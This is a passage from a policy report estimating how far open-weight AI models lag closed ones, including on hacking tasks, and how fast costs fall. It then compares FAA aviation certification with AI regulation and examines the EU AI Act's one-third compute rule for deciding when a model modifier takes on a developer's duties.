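Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test favours open models, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations, which it ran on random samples of its data to account for uncertainty. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the average would have been six months.

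Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to the data and got a lag of about 4.4 months. In its fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so over the lag it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can therefore manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, faster than closed models'. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch's average lag between open and closed models grew from three months in 2023–25 to four in 2026.

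Hugging Face's November report estimated that open models lag closed ones by two to five months, a range that 凤凰网 says comes from a combined ranking called AI World. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

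By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a stronger open model, so a figure from release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. All these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones now match, but defenders want to know how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 368.

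The lag seems to be longer in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed.

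| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks in METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | A combined ranking | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
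| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, is for GLM-5.3. Four months is a fair middle estimate of how long general ability stays restricted, and about six months is a safer estimate for hacking.

### What the benchmarks miss

Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models from the public. Leaving those models out matters a great deal for restricted abilities, which the public can't use. Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro roughly matched in AISI's tests, reached vetted partners on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka's 64-day figure excludes Mythos 5 because it was never public.

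An average can also hide big differences between subjects. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks on a software engineering test, while the leading model solved 74 per cent. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent, and most open models scored below 10 per cent. If help with a biological weapon depends on similar scientific skill, the general lag of four months probably underestimates how long open models will take to provide it.

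Matching a model's score is also easier than matching its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, though it was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 able to do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Even top scores don't guarantee competence at a job. In a November report listed on its *Our latest work* page, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index.

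Other errors make the gap look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a serious attacker would. A test run through a host may use a compressed copy that performs worse than the original. Attackers can also make up for some of an open model's weakness with extra attempts, because open models are cheap. In AISI's comparison of hacking tasks that both models solved every time, a task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. And an attacker doesn't need frontier capability if an older capability is enough to break into the target.

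### The falling price

An open model that costs a fortune to run is still out of most people's reach, so the fall in price matters too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch's estimates of the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. For a task that costs C₀ at first, the cost after t years is

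C(t) = C₀ × 13^(−t)

A task that costs $1,000 on the first day would cost about $425 after four months and $77 after a year, if the trend holds for that task. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost at first | After four months | After a year |
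|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | $1,000 | $237 | $13 |
| 13-fold | $1,000 | $425 | $77 |
| 4.7-fold | $1,000 | $597 | $213 |

The $13 is too low for a real task, because the 75-fold rate doesn't last a whole year. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower general rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell 60-fold in 45 months, which is only about threefold a year. That figure uses the price per token, so it misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices.

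Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks do not include hacking, but Epoch's work on the Firefox browser provides a real price from which to estimate future hacking costs. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If Roodman and Bye's average trend applied to hacking, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. Defenders would also pay less to search their own code for flaws.

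Hardware is the last barrier to using a restricted capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It based this on tests of knowledge and reasoning and on people's ratings of chatbot answers. A long hacking job needs more memory and many more tokens than these tests do, so home computers may take longer to catch up on that kind of work.

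### What defenders can do in four months

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that restricting an ability permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as its cost falls, and that governments should instead use the buffer to make society more resilient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues sort the measures for doing this in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Some discourage harmful use, some stop an attempt from causing harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. Patching software and screening DNA orders stop attempts, while a hospital's emergency plan limits the damage. These measures work just as well against a model running on somebody's laptop as against a closed model,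 so they don't require tracking down copies of the model.

Suppose defenders learn of an ability s months after it first appears and need P months to prepare, and open models catch up after T months. The time during which attackers have the ability and defenders aren't ready is

Exposure = max(0, s + P − T)

The table sets s at one month. The preparation times are rough guesses.

| Measure | Preparation (P) | Exposure if the lag is 4 months | Exposure if the lag is 8 months |
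|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| Make offline backups and practise running a hospital without computers | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| Update the software at DNA suppliers that already screen orders | 6 months | 3 months | 0 |
| Require every DNA supplier to screen | 24 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| Replace a hospital's outdated equipment | 36 months | 33 months | 29 months |

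Four months is about enough to patch well-maintained software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then gives users 30 days to install the fix before it publishes the details. But that schedule is for one flaw at a time, and Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000. Epoch's Firefox attacks also show that publishing a fix can help attackers, so programmers now need to get updates to users within days.

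Installing fixes takes much longer in hospitals, where some equipment runs on software too old to update. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack still disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England. A hospital can prepare backups and paper procedures within four months, but it can't replace its scanners in that time.

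Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Many already do, and they could probably adapt their software to a new threat within a year. But a buyer can avoid these checks by finding one supplier that doesn't screen. Making screening compulsory requires legislation, which can rarely be completed in four months. Enforcement can also lag, as it did with the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission couldn't enforce until a year after they began.

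For slow measures, starting early helps much more than a longer lag. A government that expects an ability and begins two years before it appears has an s of −24, which cuts the exposure for compulsory DNA screening to zero. Oversight of developers can help by making them test for dangerous abilities and warn the people who need to prepare, because those people can't use the buffer if a developer keeps a model secret and tells nobody what it can do.

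### Whether defenders stay ahead

Leading developers may keep an advantage after the buffer ends. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), point out that better algorithms and chips let more people afford a given level of ability, and also let the developers with the most computing power reach a higher one. The leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first and still have better models when others reach those abilities. They could use those models to help defenders. This seems plausible in software, where a stronger model can find and fix flaws before a weaker one is used to exploit them. It is less plausible for a pathogen, because vaccinating a population takes time even with a much better model.

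Defenders also need access and time to act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point is strongest for a big software company that can update every customer at once, but a hospital with two technicians is in the position Papadatos describes.

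Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. But the polls could easily miss attacks on companies, and the second was conducted only weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

The lag could also lengthen. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, and they are short of advanced chips. Epoch estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. The lag has stayed short despite this shortage, perhaps partly because developers distil closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their many users, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

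Developers could also stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had withheld its weights, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. The extra three months would help with DNA screening software but make little difference to a hospital's old equipment. K3.1 Pro's weights would stay in circulation, so a halt would protect only abilities that no open model has reached yet.

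## How aviation certifies manufacturers, airlines and repair stations

If rules on developers delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, lawmakers may also want rules for the people and firms further down the chain. Aviation has had such rules for a century. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires separate approvals for the design of an aircraft, the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the repair shop, as well as for pilots and mechanics.

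### From a design to a passenger flight

A company that wants to build a new airliner first needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company and the FAA agree on how the company will show that the design meets safety standards, such as those for strength and fire resistance. The company then does the calculations, ground tests and flight tests, which usually takes years.

A factory can still build a good design badly, so the company also needs a production certificate. The FAA examines how the factory checks its suppliers' parts, controls its tools and catches defects before issuing one. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. That certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

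The airline that buys the aircraft needs an operating certificate. The FAA reviews the airline's managers, manuals, training and maintenance programme, and requires it to show that it can run flights safely. A repair station needs a certificate before it can work on American-registered aircraft. Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Audit Initiated of FAA’s Oversight of Repair Station Certification Procedures* describes a five-phase process in which inspectors review and test the station's systems. The certificate also lists the kinds of work the station may do, so a station approved only for propellers can't overhaul engines.

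Pilots, mechanics and the dispatchers who plan and monitor airline flights need personal certificates from the FAA. A mechanic who signs for a repair is personally responsible for it and can lose the right to work if the signature is false.

### Changing an approved aircraft

Aircraft often fly for decades, and their owners fit new seats, radios and engines. The FAA classifies a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect safety, and as major otherwise. Minor changes go through a simple approval process, but a company needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change to someone else's design.

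Williams and colleagues, who use aviation as a case study for AI, give the example of winglets, the upturned tips that some companies add to older wings to save fuel. The company has to show that the winglets are sound and that the rest of the aircraft still works safely with them, because winglets put extra load on a wing that wasn't designed for it. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine most of the design again, the company needs a new type certificate.

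A company that makes replacement parts for another company's aircraft needs a separate approval, called a parts manufacturer approval. It has to show that its part meets the safety standards, either by proving that the design is identical to the original or by using tests and calculations. It also needs a quality system much like the aircraft manufacturer's.

### Certificate holders and inspectors

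The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* gives the number of certificate holders at the end of 2025.

| Holder | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved manufacturers | 1,312 |
| Air operators | 7,066 |
| Air agencies, mainly repair stations and training schools | 6,693 |
| Aircraft | 308,793 |
| Active pilots, including 492,313 drone pilots | 1,435,296 |
| Personnel other than pilots | 859,248 |

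Some of these categories are very broad. Approved manufacturers probably include makers of single parts. The FAA's *Air Operator 14 CFR Search* shows that air operators include charter companies, crop sprayers and helicopter firms that carry loads on a cable. There are far fewer airlines in the everyday sense. In June 2026 the FAA expected 55 airlines and two new entrants to file plans for managing flight attendants' fatigue, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Flight Attendant Tiredness Reporting*. That count would not include cargo airlines without flight attendants.

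A narrower count of manufacturers comes from the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that requires companies to look for hazards systematically. Among manufacturers, it applies to those that build aircraft, engines or propellers to their own or a licensed design, and to those that license out their designs. AIN's *FAA Issues SMS Rules Part 135 Operators* (2024) reports that the rule covered 65 such companies and 1,848 charter and commuter operators. AviationDepth's *Aviation Facilities*, an unofficial tally of FAA data, lists 5,038 repair stations. That is about 28 charter and commuter operators and 78 repair stations for each manufacturer covered by the rule.

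The FAA assigns most of its inspectors to these downstream firms.

| Area | Inspectors, end of September 2025 | Certificate holders | Holders per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 251 | 1,312 | 5.2 |
| Airlines and general aviation | 2,596 | 13,759 | 5.3 |

The second row combines air operators and air agencies. The ratios are nearly the same, but the FAA needs about ten times as many inspectors for the downstream firms because there are about ten times as many of them. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the engineers who assess designs, and because general aviation inspectors also oversee hundreds of thousands of private pilots and aircraft. Certificate holders also vary greatly in size, from Boeing to one person with a crop-spraying plane.

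Inspectors average about five certificate holders each, but a single airline can be too much for the staff assigned to it. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) describes a government audit which found that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee United Airlines' maintenance. A third of the inspector posts were vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*, and some inspectors didn't know they could ask for the airline's safety records. An article reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness adds that only two inspectors, one of whom was due to retire in 2026, covered an operation handling more than 2,000 engines. The FAA as a whole hired 338 inspectors in the 2025 financial year and lost 424.

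### Delegating the checks

The FAA could not do all this checking itself, so it authorises private people and companies, called designees, to do much of it. There were 8,452 at the end of 2025, about three for every inspector in the table. Some are experienced pilots who give flying tests, and others examine mechanics, dispatchers and parachute riggers. Another large group, the 2,320 medical designees, are doctors. If they carried out all 449,271 pilot medical examinations that the FAA reports, they averaged nearly 200 each.

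The FAA can also delegate to a whole company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to approve designs or issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and can withdraw its authority. Seventy-two organisations had this authorisation at the end of 2025.

Delegation lets the FAA use engineers who know an aircraft better than most government staff could. But an employee who finds a fault may have to delay a product that their managers are eager to sell.

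### What ties the levels together

Every ordinary aircraft has a registration number that the FAA can use to find its owner. Its maintenance records show what work was done and who approved it, and they pass to each new owner. Airlines and repair stations must report serious defects to the FAA, and manufacturers must report dangerous faults in their products when they learn of them. Operators usually contact the manufacturer too, because they need its help with the repair. A crack found by one mechanic can therefore lead to inspections of the same part worldwide.

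When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft, or to stop flying it. The directive applies to every operator, whether or not the manufacturer is still in business. The FAA can revise a directive as it learns more. In January 2026, for example, it replaced a 2024 directive on some Boeing aircraft (FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026)).

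Regulators also act on each other's findings. European regulators issued a directive on certain Leonardo helicopters in July 2025, which prompted the FAA (2026) to propose its own in January and publish the final version in May. The FAA's directive came ten months after the European one, which is slow, but in an emergency the FAA can issue a directive that takes effect immediately.

American rules apply to foreign repair stations because those companies want to work on American aircraft. ARSA, the repair stations' trade association, counts more than 1,000 of these stations and warns that some may give up their FAA certificates rather than comply with new drug and alcohol testing rules. In Europe, the FAA relies on local inspectors under an agreement signed in 2011. A later government audit, *FAA Has Not Effectively Implemented Repair Station Oversight in the European Union*, found that the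 FAA had handed over the work without making sure the local authorities were ready. In 2026, the FAA was still planning to collect data from airlines on the heavy maintenance they send abroad.

### ValuJet 592

In 1996 the low-cost airline ValuJet hired a repair contractor, SabreTech, to work on some aircraft it had bought. SabreTech's workers removed old oxygen generators, canisters that make oxygen through a chemical reaction and become very hot. They should have put safety caps on the canisters but didn't, although their paperwork recorded the caps as fitted. A clerk also labelled the canisters as empty. ValuJet loaded them into the hold of flight 592 on 11 May, and they started a fire. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

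Closer checks on the aircraft's factory would not have kept the canisters off the flight. SabreTech held an FAA repair station certificate, but that did not keep them off either. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed SabreTech for its handling of the canisters and ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold.

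The last finding supports the argument for building in safeguards upstream. A better-equipped hold might have contained the contractor's mistake, and the FAA required airlines to install the equipment after the crash. Repair contractors are no less important now. Oliver Wyman's *US civil aviation maintenance employment and economic impact* (2026) counts more than 192,000 workers at FAA-certified repair stations and about 74,000 at airlines.

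### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

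The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing made the MCAS software considerably more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change or understand its importance. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The airlines' certificates gave little protection, because they and their pilots relied on Boeing to tell them how the aircraft worked.

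A manufacturer's design fault is especially dangerous because it reaches every aircraft built to that design. On the Lion Air aircraft, the design fault combined with a repair error. Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair shop had wrongly calibrated the sensor. A safer design would have tolerated one bad sensor. The FAA later revoked the shop's certificate.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on how to respond if the nose kept moving down. Every American operator had to follow it, and foreign regulators adopted it, but it did not prevent a second crash. Regulators were able to find and ground every aircraft in the fleet, nearly 400 in all, but they did so only after that second crash. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

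Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. According to the workforce plan, the FAA has recently set out clearer steps for dealing with companies that interfere with employees doing delegated checks. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a production fault, so even a perfect design review would not have detected it.

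### AOG Technics

The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports that AOG Technics, a British company that bought and sold engine parts, sold more than 60,000 parts with forged certificates of airworthiness between January 2019 and July 2023. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered real certificates on a home computer and invented employees to sign the company's emails and documents. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that the customers included airlines, other suppliers and repair companies.

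The fraud ended after TAP Air Portugal asked the manufacturer Safran about a part (Popular Science's *Techno DJ jailed after selling 60,000 fake plane parts to major airlines*). Safran recognised the certificate as a fake and alerted the authorities. British, European and American regulators issued warnings, and airlines grounded aircraft to look for the parts. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each, but airlines and manufacturers lost more than £39 million. In February 2026, a court sentenced Zamora Yrala to four years and eight months in prison.

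Regulators approve manufacturers, airlines and repair stations, but a company that only trades parts generally needs no aviation certificate, so nobody had inspected AOG. Each buyer trusted a document without confirming it with the company that had supposedly issued it, and it took four and a half years for someone to ask. The system then recovered because the original manufacturer could check its records and operators could trace the parts.

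### Home-built aircraft and small drones

Aviation also has many small builders. An amateur can build an aeroplane at home without a type or production certificate, as long as amateurs do most of the work for their own education or recreation. The builder still has to register it, and an FAA inspector or designee examines it before it flies. It must stay within a set test area for its first hours of flight, usually 25 to 40. After that the owner can take friends up, but can't carry paying passengers.

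Home-built aircraft are more dangerous than factory-built ones. The National Transportation Safety Board found that they made up about a tenth of the private fleet in 2011 but had about a fifth of its fatal accidents. The FAA tolerates the extra risk because it falls mostly on the builder and on passengers who have seen a warning. Ultralights, the lightest single-seat aircraft, need no registration and no pilot's licence. They can't weigh more than 254 pounds or fly over towns, which limits the harm they can do to other people.

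Small drones are a closer comparison with AI because they are cheap and numerous, and their users can harm strangers. A drone hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles in January 2025 and put a hole in its wing. Licensed drone pilots now make up a third of the active pilots the FAA counts. Their number grew by 15 per cent in 2025, according to Ewing's *What FAA Data Shows About Student Pilots and a Younger Pilot Population*.

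The FAA chose light rules for small drones. Since 2016, people have been able to fly drones of up to 55 pounds commercially, but they normally have to keep them in sight (AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026)). The pilot needs a certificate, but the business doesn't need an airline certificate and the drone doesn't need a type certificate. Most drones must be registered and must broadcast their identity and position under Remote ID, a rule the FAA adopted in 2021. Manufacturers build the equipment into most new drones, so regulating a fairly small number of manufacturers helps police find a very large number of users.

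Stricter requirements apply as drones do more. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counts only seven drone companies with the kind of certificate that charter airlines hold. A proposed rule would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would show that their drones meet agreed industry standards instead of having them certified case by case (FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). The FAA would certify the automated services that help drones avoid each other.

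The Part 108 rule was still under review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA has been working towards permanent rules for 12 years, since it granted its first exemptions for commercial drones in 2014. An AI regulator that took as long would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

| In aviation | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well it carries over |
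|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of a developer's model before release | Well in principle, though approval of open weights has to come before publication |
| Production and airworthiness certificates | A check that a copy of a model is genuine | Easily, because a computer can do it |
| Airline's operating certificate | Rules for hosts and large deployers | Fairly well |
| Repair station certificate | Rules for companies that modify models for customers | Fairly well |
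| Supplemental type certificate | Approval of a major modification | Only if someone can tell which modifications are major |
| Aircraft registration | A list of every copy | Badly |
| Airworthiness directive | An order to fix or withdraw a model | Well for hosted copies, badly for downloaded ones |

Like airlines, hosts are companies with names and customers, and they run expensive equipment that they can't easily hide. There are probably somewhat over 100 hosts in the world, about twice the number of American airlines that the FAA expected to file fatigue plans. If a regulator found a dangerous fault in a model, it could order hosts to replace that version, as the FAA orders airlines to replace a part. A large hospital group or bank that runs its own model could receive the same order.

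In 2024, the FAA revoked the certificate of Santa Monica Propeller Service, a repair station in California, then changed the revocation to a suspension under a settlement. It returned the certificate only after the shop passed a new inspection in June 2026 (FAA, 2026). Hosts also have a business to lose, so the threat of closure would probably have a similar effect on them, but a hobbyist with a downloaded model has no certificate or customers to lose.

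An AI model is easier to check than an aircraft part in one respect. A developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a model's file, and anyone can use it to confirm that their copy is identical. Airlines had no such check on AOG's paper certificates. Weights also don't wear out, so an unchanged model needs no equivalent of the repairs that keep old aircraft safe. But a modified model will fail the hash check whether the modification was harmless or dangerous.

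### Where it fails

Aviation's system depends on being able to count aircraft. An airliner costs tens of millions of dollars, needs a runway and shows up on radar, and anyone who wants a second one has to buy it. People can copy a model's weights at almost no cost and send them abroad unnoticed, so no register could list every copy. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines parked every one, but a similar order would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

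Modification is the other weak point. Williams and colleagues draw two lessons from aviation. The first is to test a modified model as a whole, as the FAA does with an aircraft fitted with new winglets. This lesson applies well to AI, since fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on another.

Their second lesson is to let minor changes through with little or no oversight and fully re-evaluate major ones. This is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can usually calculate how much extra load a winglet will put on a wing, but nobody can reliably predict what a fine-tuning run will do to a model's safeguards. Often the only way to learn whether a change is minor is to run the tests from which minor changes are supposed to be exempt. Lawmakers who want a simple threshold for modifiers will have to accept that it will treat some minor changes as major and some major ones as minor.

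Even in aviation, it is hard to decide when a change requires a new certificate. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fundamental redesign of flight control software might need a new type certificate. The 737 MAX had new flight control software as well as new engines, but the FAA approved it as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the changes as modest, because airlines did not want to pay for extra pilot training. Companies that modify AI models would have a similar reason to call their changes minor.

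Aviation certification also protects mainly against accidents. Airlines and manufacturers don't want their aircraft to crash, and pilots' own lives are at risk. The FAA's workforce plan describes a policy of assuming that most companies comply willingly and keeping strong enforcement for those that break the rules on purpose. That approach would suit a company that had damaged a model's safeguards by mistake, but it would do little against someone who removed them deliberately and doesn't intend to register. Aviation deals with hijackers by other means, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, which don't depend on licensing.

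Crashes also leave evidence. Investigators can usually identify the aircraft, recover its flight recorders and read its maintenance records, which is how they linked the Lion Air crash to a repair shop in Florida. An attack planned with a model at home may leave no trace of which model was used. An AI regulator could copy all of the FAA's certificates and still lack the evidence the FAA uses to decide which rules to change.

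## Deciding when a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The EU's AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can turn it into a new one, but it doesn't explain when the modifier becomes the new model's provider and takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the Commission's answer, which distinguishes major modifications from minor ones mostly by a single number.

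### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is hard to judge, so the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modification exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

The rule covers only modifiers who are independent of the developer. Anything a developer does to its own model after pretraining, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an earlier draft also applied the one-third test to developers' own new versions, but the final guidelines do not. Cursor would therefore have to compare the compute it spent on Composer 2 with what Moonshot spent on Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot wouldn't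 have to make that kind of comparison for its own Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights, so it could be the developer.

The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed number would therefore be easier to reach with a large model than with a small one.

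Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

and the one-third line is 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 operations, which is 500,000 times less. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the rule effectively compares amounts of data. A modifier would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the line.

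If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of a threshold it uses elsewhere. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk (a third of 10^25), and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't (a third of 10^23). The model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so if its developer kept the training details secret, the amount of compute at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties could drop by a factor of 63.

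| Training on the 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to reach the one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | Equal |
| Enough to reach the fallback line | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times less |
| As much text as the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 17,000 times less |
| A small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 | 500,000 times less |

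The rule therefore exempts nearly all modifiers from a provider's duties, including anyone who removes a model's safeguards with little compute. The European Commission could in principle still treat such a person as a provider, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying standard mentions systemic risk. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies the one-third compute threshold.

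For cheap modifications, most of the responsibility stays with the developer. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should take on systemic-risk duties because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such extensive changes. By the same logic, a developer should foresee that someone will spend a few hundred dollars removing its model's refusals, and should allow for this when assessing the risks. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't give the developer of an open-weight model a lasting safeguard.

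A modifier that takes on a developer's duties has fairly light ones if the original model poses no systemic risk. It needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the same systemic-risk duties as the original developer.

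Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes an extra trigger in the draft guidelines, which would have covered a modifier whose work took the combined compute past 10^25 operations. The final guidelines do not list this trigger. A company could now take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, add 2 × 10^24, and produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold. On the usual test it would not become the provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

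The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, so the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) is probably mistaken in giving their publication date as 18 July 2026. Enforcement has begun, however. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

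More modifiers may exceed the compute threshold as training after pretraining grows. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that such training may have made up 40 per cent of the compute for OpenAI's o1. A company that did as much training on another developer's pretrained model would use compute equal to two-thirds of the original model's, which is twice the threshold.

### High-risk systems

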